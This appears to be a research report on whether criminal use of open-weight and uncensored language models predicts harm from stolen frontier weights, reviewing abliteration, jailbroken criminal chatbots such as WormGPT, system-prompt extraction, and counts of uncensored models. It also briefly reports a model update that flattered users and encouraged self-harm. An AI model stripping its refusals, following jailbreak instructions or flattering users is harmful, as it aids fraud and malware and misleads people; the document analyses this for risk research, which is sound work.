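# Criminal use of open-weight and uncensored language models as evidence about stolen frontier models

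## Why freely available models might stand in for stolen ones

A large language model produces text by doing calculations on its input with billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. RAND, an American research institute, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Weights are stored as ordinary files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model or edit the weights to change how it behaves.

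An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, stays on machines that its developer or a licensed host controls, and customers can only send it requests over the internet. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction. Open-weight models are also called "open source", usually inaccurately, because most developers keep their training data and training pipeline to themselves, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Someone who has the weights can misuse a model without the data or the pipeline.

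Someone could also steal or leak the weights of a closed model. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below the third of five levels on a RAND scale for protecting weights, a standard that may stop criminals but not the best state hackers. There is no direct evidence of what criminals and extremists would do with the weights of a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability. But they have been able to download capable open-weight models for years, and what they did with them is at least partly on record.

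### What a developer loses when users hold the weights

When a developer hosts its own model, users can reach the model only through the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this lets the developer do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, notice anomalies, investigate abuse, cut off accounts, improve the safeguards and, as a last resort, shut the model down. The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded.

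*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who run their own copy of a model can escape its safeguards. Filters that inspect a model's inputs and outputs are separate programs, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them off. Monitoring, identity checks and bans work only on requests that pass through the developer's service, and requests to a private copy don't. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the copy, but the user can change the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards. AISI reports that the safeguards in recent open-weight models hardly hindered its testers, even before anyone modified them.

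A developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, the existing copies would still work.

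An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it seldom or never refuses a request. An abliterated model is an uncensored model made by editing the weights directly to remove refusals. Removing refusals does not add knowledge, so a model that could not design a working attack before the change still cannot do so afterwards. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but there the provider can see them and respond.

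Tse and colleagues observe that one professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the field, notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves and that the worry is highly motivated malicious actors. The removal has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, says in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a job once reserved for senior data scientists is now open to anyone with an internet connection and a cheap laptop. Schwartz also points to legitimate uses, such as security research and catching criminals, so downloading an uncensored model is not by itself a sign of criminal purpose.

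### The case for a proxy

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a leading frontier model's weights were stolen and then used for crime. Two kinds of event are similar enough to be mistaken for one.

One is leaked access. Fortune (2026) covered a leak in April 2026 in which unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers an Anthropic risk report, describes an unauthorised route to several models that stayed open for weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic could do this only because the model had never left its machines, whereas a thief who had copied the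 files would still have had a working model.

The other is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in this way. Distillation produces a different model that imitates some of what the original can do, without copying the original's weights.

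Open-weight models are the obvious place to look for evidence about what criminals would do with stolen frontier models. Someone with a downloaded copy is in much the same position as someone with a stolen one, because the developer can neither see nor stop what they do with it, and they can alter the model as they like. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists removing safety training among the things a thief could do with a stolen model, and people already do this to free ones. Open weights also give this freedom to small actors, such as a lone fraudster or a handful of extremists, who could never break into a frontier laboratory. If unsupervised access were enough to make such people much more dangerous, there should already be some sign of it.

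### Three conditions

Criminal use of freely available models is evidence about stolen ones only to the extent that the two cases involve similar users, model capabilities, and obstacles to use.

An open release reaches everybody at once, whereas a thief can choose who gets a stolen model. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users into ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer, and they stress that an open release cannot be limited to some of these groups. A government that steals a model may keep it to itself, in which case petty criminals never use it and their record with free models has little bearing on the outcome. That record becomes relevant if the thief sells copies widely or posts the files online.

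Capability is the condition most plainly not met, since the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier, by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills according to AISI. A lag of that size would matter little if harm rose smoothly with capability, but a great deal if some crimes become feasible only above a threshold that closed models have crossed and open ones have not. Developers also choose which weights to publish, and careful ones hold back a model that looks too dangerous in testing, while a thief looks for the models that developers thought worth guarding. So even if the average capability gap closed, freely available models would still be less dangerous as a group than the models worth stealing.

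The obstacles between having the files and doing harm with them are hardware, skill, and the harness, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Tse and colleagues judge that running and retraining the biggest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Stolen weights would probably be harder to use than open ones, at least at first, because a thief would lack most of what comes with popular open models: instructions, compatible software, and volunteers who shrink the models to fit smaller machines.

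Because free models are weaker than a stolen frontier model, their record of criminal use underestimates the harm a stolen one would bring, but because they are easier to use, it also overestimates that harm. Differences between users could bias the estimate either way, depending on whether the thief keeps the weights or spreads them. Theft could therefore do serious harm even if criminals have done little with open-weight models, and it could do less harm than a bad record would suggest.

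### What a natural experiment would need

Even if freely available models were a perfect proxy for stolen ones, researchers would still need to show that the models caused any change in crime. Cybercrime was growing before language models existed, and a rise in attacks after a model's release may have nothing to do with the model. Researchers cannot randomly assign some criminals to receive uncensored models and others to go without. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes one condition and lets them estimate its effect.

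Measuring the effect of a model's release requires a change with a known date, a comparison, and an observable outcome. Publishing a strong model's weights can provide the dated change, because it lets anyone obtain files that only the developer had before. In practice, though, the change is often gradual. Developers may release a model first to vetted partners, then through a hosted service, and only later as a download, and users may need weeks to build a harness that makes it useful.

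The comparison stands in for what would have happened without the release. Suppose that a new model helps with one type of attack and not with another. The estimate is then

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

where A counts the attacks that the model helps with and B the attacks that it does not. With invented numbers: if A rises from 100 a month to 140 and B from 100 to 125, the release accounts for 15 extra attacks, not 40. The subtraction is valid only if A and B would have moved in step had the release never happened. That is a demanding assumption in a field where closed models, attack tools and defences all change within the same few months. It also fails if criminals switch from B to A because A has become easier, since the fall in B then inflates the estimate.

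The method is weakest here at measuring the outcome. Researchers can count at least some attacks, but they usually can't tell whether a given attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or none at all.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Running a model on hardware that one controls is called self-hosting, and it leaves no records with any provider. The model does not even need an internet connection, as Michigan Public notes, which is why what is known about the use of altered models consists largely of anecdotes. (Open-weight models are not always self-hosted. Many people use them through commercial services, which can keep logs as any other provider does.)

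A provider can observe some of the criminal use of models on its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted on its service between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators identified more than 20 organisations targeted in one espionage campaign, and in another case they could tell that intruders had used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Anthropic also reports no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one case of distillation. That finding carries some weight because the company had logs to search, although it can only count the misuse its investigators recognised. A report that nobody has found criminals self-hosting a particular open-weight model carries much less weight, since investigators have no such logs.

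If criminals use a self-hosted model in 20 serious incidents, and investigators have an independent 2% chance of tracing the model in each, the chance that they trace it in none is about 67% (0.98^20). With a 50% chance per incident, it would be about one in a million. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true detection rate. But if the rate is low, investigators are likely to find nothing whether misuse is absent or moderately common, and only very frequent misuse would probably be detected.

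Self-hosted use is discovered when people boast or ask for help on forums, when they leave a server exposed to the internet, or when investigators recover files from an attack. Careless users are more likely to be discovered in these ways, so the known cases probably make users of such models look less competent than they are. Tse and colleagues suggest another workaround, which is to use the abuse that providers see on comparable closed services as a guide to unseen misuse. This can reveal types of misuse but not how often they occur with downloaded models, since the people with most to hide have the best reason to avoid a monitored service.

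### Intent, capability and harm

The evidence that does exist measures different things, and much of the disagreement over it comes from treating one as another.

Michigan Public gives the example of a cybercrime forum member asking how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls. The post is evidence of intent, but it does not establish that any calls took place or that the model was any good at making them.

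Capability is what a model can do when a skilled person uses it. AISI measures it by having models attack simulated corporate networks, which it cautions lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected real network. A high score means that an attack of that kind is possible with the model, whether or not anyone has the will, skill and hardware to attempt it. For this reason, Tse and colleagues put the source of a threat and the capability that enables it under separate headings.

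Realised harm, meaning money lost, data stolen or people hurt, is what ultimately matters, but it is the hardest to attribute. For model theft, the relevant measure is the narrower one of marginal harm, which is the harm people do with a model beyond what they would have done without it. Anthropic calls much the same difference "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A criminal who uses an uncensored model to write a fraudulent email, and would otherwise have written it by hand in ten minutes, has added almost nothing. The baseline also changes as free models improve. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would sell for much if free models are only a couple of months behind. The same reasoning applies to harm, since a stolen model adds only what its holders could not already do with the best model they can download.

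## Studies of the underground market, from WormGPT onward

Since 2023, sellers on hacking forums and the messaging app Telegram have rented out chatbots that they promise will answer anything, so criminals don't have to set up an unrestricted model themselves. Researchers have read the advertisements and bought and tested some of the products, which makes this market one of the longest-running sources of evidence on what criminals want from language models. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because much of what sellers call uncensored AI is a jailbroken closed model.

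### The original WormGPT

In February 2023 a programmer who went by "Last" began work on a chatbot called WormGPT. Simonovich (2025) describes its short history in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, a report for the security company Cato Networks. Last announced it on Hack Forums in March and began selling it there in June. It ran on GPT-J, a small model with six billion weights that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021 for anyone to download. Access cost roughly €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

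WormGPT became widely known in July through Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a post by the security firm SlashNext. Its author, Daniel Kelley, asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive". He based this on one email and did not report trying it on anybody, and the post ends by offering a demonstration of SlashNext's product. WormGPT's maker claimed to have trained it on malware data but kept the datasets secret, so nobody outside the project could check whether the extra training had happened or had helped.

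WormGPT's maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, made modest claims for it in an interview with Krebs on Security (2023). He said that about 200 customers had paid and that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", apart from its large dataset. He also said he had begun to block requests about ransomware and financial crime and wanted to market the service as uncensored rather than criminal. In late July, though, he was still assuring forum users that it would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. Krebs published the interview on 8 August 2023, and the project closed the same day, with media attention given as the reason.

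### What researchers got for their money

The first systematic study of the market covers the same months. In *Malla* (their word for malicious applications of language models), Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) gathered 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums by keyword search, had GPT-4 pick out the likely ones, and checked those by hand. Only 25 listings, from 11 sellers, advertised language-model services, 14 in all. The study's headline figure of 212 also includes 198 chatbots that produced malicious content on request, which people had built on two public hosting platforms, Poe and FlowGPT.

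Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, so the most thorough study of this market did not test WormGPT, its most famous product. Other WormGPT customers complained on the forums that they had also paid without getting access.

The researchers identified the model behind seven of the services, either by inspecting code and network traffic or by training a classifier to recognise each model's style of answer. Six ran on OpenAI's closed models. The seventh, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Of the 198 public chatbots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5 and only two on an open-weight model.

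The scores below come from 31 malicious requests, which Lin and colleagues put to each service three times. An answer passed if it had the right format, worked (code had to compile, web pages had to display, emails had to be easy to read), and got past common detection tools.

| Service | Price | Underlying model | Code that passed | Emails that passed | Web pages that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
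| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 (closed) | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 (closed) | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 (closed) | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Llama 2, uncensored (open-weight) | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 19% | 0% | 13% |
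| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 5% | 0% | 27% |

A service's price did not indicate its quality. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, outperformed BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, on code and emails and matched it on web pages. The only service that used an open-weight model did poorly throughout. When the researchers tested the models directly, the two Davinci models again outperformed the two open-weight ones.

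Lin and colleagues label the Davinci models "uncensored" because they answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. But OpenAI ran them, and when it retired them in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working. FreedomGPT, which ran on downloadable weights, was still available in March. OpenAI was apparently retiring old products rather than targeting the criminal services.

An answer could pass the evaluation without being dangerous. The researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two specific, publicly known flaws in a piece of call-centre software, and received 50 programs. Of these, 22 compiled and none worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw. Some attack code did succeed against a training platform built with deliberate weaknesses, so the services could handle textbook examples. In a separate test, 83 paid participants in the United States judged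 emails without knowing their origin. They recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into handing over money or passwords, but only 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The gap for fake websites was wider, 73% against 58%. So the chatbots of 2023 produced less convincing phishing emails and fake websites than criminals had made without them. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are not a guide to what a criminal can get today.

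The study gives a revenue figure only for WormGPT. The researchers found two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to the service and counted 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They say the amounts matched the service's prices, but the 57 payments in Ethereum average only about $27, less than half the lowest reported monthly price. The last payment arrived five weeks after the announced closure, so some of this money probably bought nothing. Even if all of it is counted, WormGPT was a small business, taking in about $16,000 a month to split among several programmers.

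### One name, many models

After the closure, other sellers took over the name. Simonovich gained access to two chatbots that sellers had advertised as WormGPT on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request. He then got each to reveal its system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's input. The newer chatbot identified itself as Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, instructed to ignore Grok's restrictions. The older chatbot's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the chatbot gave technical details consistent with Mixtral's design.

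The Grok identification is less certain than the Mixtral one because it depends on the chatbot's own answers, and chatbots can be wrong about what they are. Neither xAI nor Mistral responded to requests for comment for CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. If Simonovich is right, sellers used the same brand for a closed model and an open-weight one.

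Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two later products. WormGPT 4 went on sale around the end of September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for life. The lifetime price is little more than four months' subscription, which suggests that the seller doesn't expect the service to last. Its makers won't say what model it uses. It gave Unit 42 a working script that encrypts the PDF files on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note. KawaiiGPT, which appeared in July 2025, is free. Its developer reported more than 500 registered users, and Unit 42 got it running on most Linux systems in under five minutes. The attack scripts it wrote were basic, and Unit 42 acknowledges that one of them contained nothing very new. However, Unit 42 worries that beginners no longer need to know how to write such scripts themselves.

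KawaiiGPT, which its developer presents as a custom-built model, simply passes requests on to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, according to *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of the market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro. DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 have open weights, but KawaiiGPT's users are not self-hosting them.

Ciancaglini and Sancho found a similar misstatement by a more expensive service, Xanthorox, which charges $300 a month for what it advertises as an uncensored model on its own machines. Their analysis indicates that it secretly forwards requests to mainstream models, including one of Google's Gemini models. They found no model that criminals had built themselves and were running on criminal infrastructure. The typical product was a maintained jailbreak for a commercial model, which they think makes business sense because training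 a competitive model would cost far more than using someone else's. They also note that anyone can download uncensored models and run them at home, but that none of those was as strong as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox.

By contrast, the security company Group-IB found that several sellers offer self-hosted models from $30 a month and have more than 1,000 users between them, according to Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops*. Xanthorox's sellers also said they hosted their own model, which is a reason to be careful with claims of self-hosting. Sellers have a motive to make this claim whether or not it's true, because customers fear that a commercial provider will log what they type. The operator of DIG AI, a free service that the security company Resecurity found in September 2025, said instead that it ran on a version of ChatGPT. The researchers did not verify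 this either, according to eSecurity Planet's *DIG AI*.

By 2026 fraud against buyers had become a routine part of the trade. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services and treats their names as disposable. It describes prices as too volatile to be more than a rough guide. Rapid7 found that criminals at the cheap end of the market mostly use free tools or stolen accounts on legitimate AI services, and it considers the trade in stolen accounts more important than people assume. CSO Online (2026) reports a count by the security company Halcyon in which WormGPT leads the market for criminal chatbots, but as a name shared by several operators, some of whom take buyers' money and deliver nothing.

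### What the customers say

Two academic studies looked at the people these sellers are trying to reach. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 discussions posted on 21 cybercrime forums in the first seven months of 2025. Forum members mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but only six came up more than twice. Members were more interested in legitimate products. ChatGPT appeared in 32 discussions and DeepSeek in 17, compared with 13 for WormGPT and nine for FraudGPT. Experienced members tended to distrust the criminal brands. One told a newcomer looking for DarkGPT that it sounded like marketing to attract beginners.

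Members liked open-weight models because they refuse less and because nobody can monitor a copy running at home, but several thought them too weak for serious work. One wrote in June 2025 that a home computer would never deliver even 1% of what the commercial services offer. This was an exaggeration then, and open-weight models have since become much stronger. Still, this view helps explain why Dupont and colleagues found so much effort going into jailbreaks for closed models.

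Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, worked on a much larger scale. They started with a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, extracted 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of these closely. They later extended the data to July 2026. Fewer than 25 discussions featured WormGPT at any one time. Discussion of criminal AI brands has declined since early 2024 and has consisted mostly of requests for free access and speculation about the future. They found no significant evidence of anyone describing success with these products, either for learning or for building working tools.

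One study quotes a farewell message from the apparent developers of a much-publicised service, unnamed in the study, that ran on GPT-J. The developers complained about press coverage and said anybody could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

Jailbreaking has become harder, according to Hughes and colleagues. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for the big commercial models usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some switched to jailbreaking downloaded models, where nobody can patch the jailbreak, but found these models slower, less useful and demanding on hardware. By their account, criminals had to choose between a strong model that was hard to jailbreak and a weaker one that would comply. Someone with stolen frontier weights could have a model that was both strong and compliant, but would need even more powerful hardware to run it.

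How much that would help the ordinary forum member is less clear. Hughes and colleagues credit refusals with adding enough friction to keep novices from misusing AI on a large scale. But they also found that jailbroken criminal chatbots did little to help beginners overcome their lack of skill. Petty cybercrime relies on cheap, ready-made scripts, and beginners who tried to write their own with AI could not tell when the code was wrong. Since January 2026, large numbers of forum members have started using Claude, mainly for the generic programming that any business needs, legal or not. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. If these findings are right, an unrestricted frontier model would first benefit people who already know how to use one.

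### Advertisements, customers and crimes

The market leaves little doubt that people want unrestricted models. On FlowGPT, the malicious chatbots that Lin and colleagues identified averaged about 10,600 uses each, nearly three times the average for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. But a chatbot that will write malware will also tell crude jokes and play erotic roles, and the usage figures don't distinguish between these uses. Channel membership figures have a similar limitation. One WormGPT imitation had some 7,500 members on Telegram, but an unknown share of them were researchers or just curious.

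Counts of advertisements are a worse measure of criminal use. CSO Online reports that Halcyon found 38 posts offering AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. Criminal use of AI is very unlikely to have grown 39-fold in two months. A few sellers posting the same offer in many channels could produce such a jump, and the count also includes other products, such as tools for identity fraud. The increase is some evidence of how heavily sellers were advertising.

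Lin and colleagues tried to connect the market to actual crime. They compared the phishing emails and web pages they had generated using these services against 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages, and found no close match. No one had previously reported the malicious code they generated to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. But language models rarely write the same thing twice, so the search would probably have found no match even if criminals had been using these services every day.

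Most reports on this market come from companies that sell protection against the threat they describe. This seems to affect their conclusions more than their observations. Unit 42 calls unrestricted models "a new baseline for digital risk" based on a few simple scripts, some ransom notes and two small Telegram channels. But Trend Micro and Rapid7 report much that goes against their commercial interest, including the scams and the false claims about technology. Hughes and colleagues warn that vendors have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and the academics are more sceptical. They are not fully independent, since Dupont and colleagues got their data from Flare Systems, a security company that employs one of the three researchers.

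The academic studies also have a limited view of closed groups. Hughes and colleagues used forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that closed groups and larger operations may behave differently. They argue that a real breakthrough would have led to a trade in tools and tutorials on the open forums by now, as earlier ones did. That argument works for techniques that make money when people sell them, but it is less convincing for a method that is worth more to its owner as a secret. Dupont and colleagues caution that forum members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Their sample did include invitation-only forums, but some of the people posting there were presumably undercover analysts.

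Capable groups also have little reason to buy from this market, because anyone who can download and run an uncensored model does not need to pay $50 a month to a seller who may just be forwarding requests to Google. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), 62.5% of 32 forum listings that named uncensored models promoted finished applications. In the rest, skilled users explained how to build a private one. The security company ReliaQuest likewise describes criminals moving from branded products to mainstream models, jailbroken ones and uncensored open-weight ones. Market studies therefore mostly cover buyers who lacked the skill or confidence to manage without a seller.

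## Counts of uncensored models and of exposed servers

People who don't buy uncensored models from a seller usually download them from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing model weights. They leave few traces on criminal forums, but researchers can count the uncensored models that others have uploaded and the servers running open-weight models that careless owners have left exposed. Both counts are large, but how relevant they are to crime depends on what each researcher counted.

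### Finding the models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* has the most thorough count. Three of the four researchers behind it had also worked on *Malla*. They could not test every model because Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and just installing them on one machine, at ten minutes each, would have taken 13 years.

Researchers identified uncensored models by the older models they were built from and the data they were trained on. Uploaders often don't say whether a model refuses harmful requests, but many do give this other information. For example, the description of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention safeguards, but it lists a training dataset known to contain harmful content.

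The researchers first gathered 17,104 candidate models and 1,309 datasets connected with them. They found the models mostly by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". They then labelled a seed set of 1,218 models that a directory or the uploaders had described as uncensored, 1,218 censored models whose developers reported safety training, and 171 datasets. Of the datasets, 82 were censored, 50 had toxic content, and 39 were versions from which someone had deleted refusals and similar material.

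Next they joined all the models and datasets into a graph, with an arrow from each item to anything that people had made from it by training, merging, compressing or copying. They converted each item's description into a long list of numbers and trained a graph attention network, a neural network that classifies an item partly by its neighbours. For each item *v* the network computes

$$h'_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu} \, W h_u$$

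where the sum runs over the neighbours *u* of *v*, *h* is an item's list of numbers, *W* is a matrix that the network learns in training, and α is the weight it gives to each neighbour. A final step converts the result into a probability that the item is uncensored. A model with an uninformative description can therefore get its label from its relatives.

The researchers tested the network on parts of the seed set held back from training. About 98.9% of the models it labelled uncensored had that label in the seed set, and it found 98.9% of the models labelled uncensored there. Keyword matching classified only 74% of models correctly. But the seed set was fairly easy to sort, since it contrasted self-declared uncensored models with models from organisations that advertise their safety work. These figures don't cover the ambiguous models in between, which are harder to classify.

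As a better check, the researchers ran 106 models on 55 harmful requests each and searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal. The 84 uncensored models complied with 69% of the requests on average, and the 22 censored ones with 23%. The uncensored models complied with 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content, even though many of them are made for it. Two other language models graded how harmful the answers were. The test measures willingness to answer, so an answer can score as very harmful even if the malware in it would never run.

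### What the 11,598 models are

The network labelled 11,598 of the candidates uncensored. About three-quarters of these (8,647) are copies of other models, compressed to fit on smaller machines. Of the remaining 2,951, uploaders made 1,620 by further training, 744 by merging models, and only 548 by abliteration.

The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in all, but the ten most popular account for nearly half of that total. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Mistral-7B-v0.1 leads with almost 20 million, and the top ten also includes GPT-J, the model behind the original WormGPT. Most of the ten are general-purpose models released with few or no safeguards, so nobody had to remove safeguards from them. People download Mistral-7B for many ordinary reasons, so its downloads are weak evidence of demand for uncensored AI. Download counts can also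 overstate the number of users, because one person or automated system can fetch the same files many times.

The uploaders' tags and descriptions better indicate what the models are for. The researchers found 3,446 models for sexual role-play and 2,369 for adult storytelling, but only 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Some models fall into several groups. The offensive cybersecurity models are 3.6% of the total, and some of their users are professionals whom companies pay to attack the companies' own systems.

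### Applications and forums

The researchers also looked for products built on these models and confirmed that 52 of 853 web applications advertising uncensored services used at least one. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. In 29 of the 37, they found character prompts that users could turn to sexual role-play involving children. This was the most serious abuse in the study, and it was unrelated to hacking.

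On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the researchers found 229 applications that used uncensored models. Most had harmless purposes, such as processing documents or running a voice assistant. The researchers classed 14 as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. They also collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and narrowed them to the study's 32.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports "hundreds of malicious applications" in its abstract, but its detailed results support 57, of which ten concern hacking or malicious code. Its definition of cybercrime includes adult role-play and storytelling, much of which is legal. The count probably misses some applications, though, because the researchers could identify the underlying models for only 65 of the 188 most promising web applications. A criminal who uses a private copy of a model also has no reason to publish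 an application.

### Why the counts differ

By May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. It also cites research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), which the US Department of Homeland Security supports, showing that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by all other methods. One reason is Heretic, a free program that automates the process. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) put the July count of models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic at more than 6,500. An academic study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), drew on 8,608 modified models.

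| Count | Date | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,598 | July 2025 | Every model classed as uncensored, including compressed copies and models that never had safeguards | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| 548 | July 2025 | The part of the 11,598 made by abliteration | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| 8,608 | 2025 | Models that people modified to weaken safeguards | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
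| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Michigan Public |
| Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Stokel-Walker |

The table's figures of 11,598 and 6,500 do not show a decline, because the larger number includes models such as Mistral-7B, which no uploader would tag as abliterated. The count of 548 abliterated models also looks too low, since Michigan Public gives about 600 for the year before. This is probably because the researchers put most models under a single method, so a compressed copy of an abliterated model was counted as compressed.

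Differences in definition cannot easily explain the tenfold rise in abliterated models since 2024. But the rise measures how easy these models have become to make. When a developer releases a popular model, several people may abliterate it, and others may compress each version into several sizes. The count then rises by dozens, although users have gained only one new model.

It is easier to show that uncensored models comply with unsafe requests than to show how people use them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 representative modified models and found that they complied with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified models, which averaged 19.2%. In April 2026, NCITE (2026) let members of Congress ask uncensored models about attacks and explosives, and the models answered in detail. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of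 Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The session showed how easy the models are to obtain, but nobody there checked whether the advice would work.

### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, according to ConductAtlas's summary of its policy. Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It's hard to see how someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result has met that duty. The company can remove models and suspend accounts, yet thousands of these models remain online.

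Enforcement depends largely on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains how any user can report a model, which opens a public discussion. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* confirms that the site did not screen uploads for missing safeguards, and found a warning label about unsuitable content on only 16.5% of the uncensored models. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. A general-purpose model without refusals is harder to recognise as a violation than one advertised for crime, because novelists and fraudsters can use the same file.

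Stricter rules on Hugging Face would have a limited effect. A third of the 11,598 models were also available on at least one of five other sites, mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Michigan Public that he was working to keep it available even if platforms took abliterated models down. Hugging Face would have much clearer grounds for removing stolen frontier weights, but if a thief posted them publicly, people could also copy them to other sites.

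### Who uses uncensored models

Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Mainstream chatbots sometimes turn down innocent requests involving fiction about violence or sex, medical questions or security work, because these come close to topics that developers train them to avoid. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts 390 models for medical advice and anatomy. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told Michigan Public that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Models without refusals are also sold openly. One company's *Platform overview* advertises a hosted one to security teams, content moderators and developers who need training data.

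Weidmann defends such models by comparing AI to a search engine and objecting to a few companies deciding what is acceptable to ask. His argument is about who should control information, and whether it is right does not depend on how many of his users are criminals.

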